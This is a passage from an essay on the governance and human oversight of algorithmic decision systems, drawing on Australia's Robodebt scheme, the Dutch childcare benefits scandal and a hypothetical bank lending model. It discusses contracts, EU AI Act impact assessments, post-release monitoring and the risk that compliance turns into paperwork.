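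Some people did challenge their debts, and numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each successful challenge could help the person who brought it, but nobody used the decisions to correct the rule for everyone else. The scheme had also drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government persisted until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's bank regulator, APRA. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

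### Knowledge in one company, overseers in another

The Dutch benefits service ran its model itself, yet its data specialists and caseworkers seem to have had no regular way to learn from each other. In the loan system, the data specialists and loan officers also work for separate organisations, linked by a contract. The provider knows it had few records for recent arrivals, but it does not employ the officers or decide how many files they handle. The bank, which employs them, has probably never seen the training data.

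The provider and the bank each need information from the other. The AI Act requires the provider to give the bank instructions and to monitor the system after release. Monitoring requires the bank's overrides and repayment records, which contain personal data and commercial secrets. A contract could avoid much of this problem by having the bank send monthly totals of overrides, broken down by reason, system version and type of applicant, instead of individual files. In return, the provider could promise to investigate any reason that comes up more than an agreed number of times.

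For McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, poor communication was a common theme. They interviewed 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the UK, with jobs ranging from cybersecurity to marketing, about how their organisations assess AI. These are some of the concerns they recorded:

| Concern | Interviewees, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Companies rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
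| They have to take other companies' compliance on blind faith | 10 |
| Departments work in silos or communicate poorly | 10 |
| Lines of responsibility need to be clearer | 10 |
| Auditors face financial pressure to sign off compliance | 2 |

The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, and none was a machine learning engineer, so the table cannot show how common these problems are across the industry. However, people in quite different jobs ran into the same problems. The figure for blind faith is particularly relevant to the bank, because an officer cannot make up for a weakness that her employer assumed the provider had fixed.

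The figure for silos suggests that a good contract would not be enough. The bank's legal department might receive the provider's warning and file it without telling the people who design the officer's screen.

### One set of evidence for several frameworks

A provider may also have to show much the same thing several times. It might follow the AI Act because it has to, ISO/IEC 42001 because customers want a certificate, and the NIST framework because it sells in the United States. All three cover risk management, human oversight and documentation, but in different terms. If a different team writes the file for each, one file may state that the system is wrong for 30 percent of self-employed applicants while another still gives an older figure.

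Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, tried to merge the three frameworks for use with AI in transport. They extracted 154 obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the NIST framework. They combined these into 12 shared controls, supported by 20 documents, most of which serve all three frameworks. They calculated that this would cut separate evidence by about 46 percent for systems spread across vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, and by between 25 and 50 percent for simpler arrangements.

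The work also deals with responsibility split between organisations. In its example, a cloud company updates a model, the update changes how a roadside unit behaves, and the danger appears in a car, so three organisations each hold part of the record of what happened. Butt and colleagues assign each control to the place where someone can enforce it and observe the evidence. For lending, the provider would keep the record of data gaps and the bank would keep the record of overrides, with a shared version number so that an auditor could connect them.

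The researchers found these savings by applying their own software to four scenarios and their own list of obligations. They say practitioners have not yet tested whether the software makes organisations ready to comply. Merging also carries a risk, because the three frameworks serve different purposes. A single document on human oversight could satisfy a management auditor by describing how officers prevent bad loans, yet leave out wrongful refusals. The shared control would have to meet the strictest of the three purposes, not just what they have in common.

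### Stopping, monitoring and appeals

Even a well-informed officer can correct only the file in front of her. If she and her colleagues find the same fault every week, someone must have the authority to suspend the system. That person should preferably not be the manager whose budget depends on the system, as the Dutch service's €25 million target shows.

Stopping a system also means stopping the use of its results. The Dutch model ran for the last time in late 2019, but the government's analysis found that officials kept using its old scores until July 2020, for example to help choose addresses for joint inspections. A bank that suspended the loan system would need to know whether its marketing or debt collection departments still had copies of the scores.

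Selective review makes monitoring after release more important, because the officer no longer sees most decisions. In the loan example, the 9,000 unflagged applications contain 150 errors, or about 1.7 percent. The bank could have senior staff carefully recheck a random 600 of these each year and expect to find about 10 errors. If they found 30, the flags would probably no longer be working, and the bank could go back to wider review while the provider investigated.

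An impact assessment can bring the requirements together. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and banks that use high-risk credit scoring, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The bank must identify who could be harmed and how, and describe its arrangements for oversight and complaints. It has to draw on the provider's instructions to do this, so a vague sentence in them about "limited data for some groups" would weaken the assessment as well as the officer's reviews.

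The assessment also has to come early enough to change something. Managers at the Dutch benefits service approved the data protection impact assessment for their model in March 2021, eight months after they had permanently shut it down. The assessment explained that the model used the age of the citizen service number to determine how long someone had been in the country. Had it been written in 2013, a reader might have asked why that mattered. The service took a much better approach with a newer model for selecting rent benefit applications, running a pilot in 2024 to complete its assessments before regular use.

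Appeals can reveal mistakes that everyone inside the organisation has missed, but few people appeal. The nearly 93,000 Dutch selections led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. In the service's sample of 600 childcare files selected by the model, 67 applicants objected or asked for a revision, and 46 succeeded. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of different outcomes, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to object, so the true error rate could have been much lower than their success rate suggests. Still, a success rate of more than two thirds should have prompted someone to check similar files where nobody had complained.

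The Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined the tax office only after families had spent years in debt, which the fines could not undo. In 2021 it fined the office €2.75 million for discriminatory practices linked to the childcare scandal. In 2022 it imposed another fine of €3.7 million for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). One of the breaches listed in EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) concerned the data protection officer's role in the impact assessment.

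They probably did not change government practice much. The authority said in its 2023 annual report that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry (quoted in DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). A second inquiry, in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that officials had disregarded legal safeguards, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. It warned that the underlying patterns remained. Many of the necessary rules already existed, so adding more would not have helped without enforcement.

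### Whether added duties become paperwork

The best argument against extending the list of requirements is that each new duty takes staff time, and documents are easier to produce than good decisions. A bank that must complete an impact assessment, a monitoring plan and an oversight policy may give all three to a compliance team that does not work with loan officers. Six of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed already reported having too little time or money to test for bias and reduce it. If the bank pays for the new documents from the budget for that work, its documentation could improve while the system itself gets worse.

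The way people check compliance can make this more likely. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into specific checks. It distinguishes controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system performs. It lists several tests for technical robustness, such as exposing a system to extreme cases, but all seven of its checks for human agency and oversight are controls. An assessor could confirm that the officer has an override button and that the system logs her actions without finding out whether her overrides are usually right.

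Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and a bank could use its old applications to add the missing test. But a company under pressure will probably do only what is on the list.

But missing paperwork also did harm. The Dutch authority could prove that the model had used citizenship because it obtained eight scorecards, dating from March 2016 to April 2019, that listed the indicators and their weights. For earlier years, it had to rely on what the tax office said. Whoever saved those scorecards may have thought of them as routine records. In Australia, if a cabinet paper had disclosed the use of income averaging, ministers might have asked whether the practice was legal.

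These examples only support keeping documents that someone can use to change a decision. The bank could apply this test to each duty. A record of data gaps is useful if it changes which files the system flags, and a log of overrides is useful if the provider has to respond to it. If the bank's oversight policy would be the same whatever the error rate, it is probably just paperwork, and the hours spent updating it would be better spent reviewing the flagged files.
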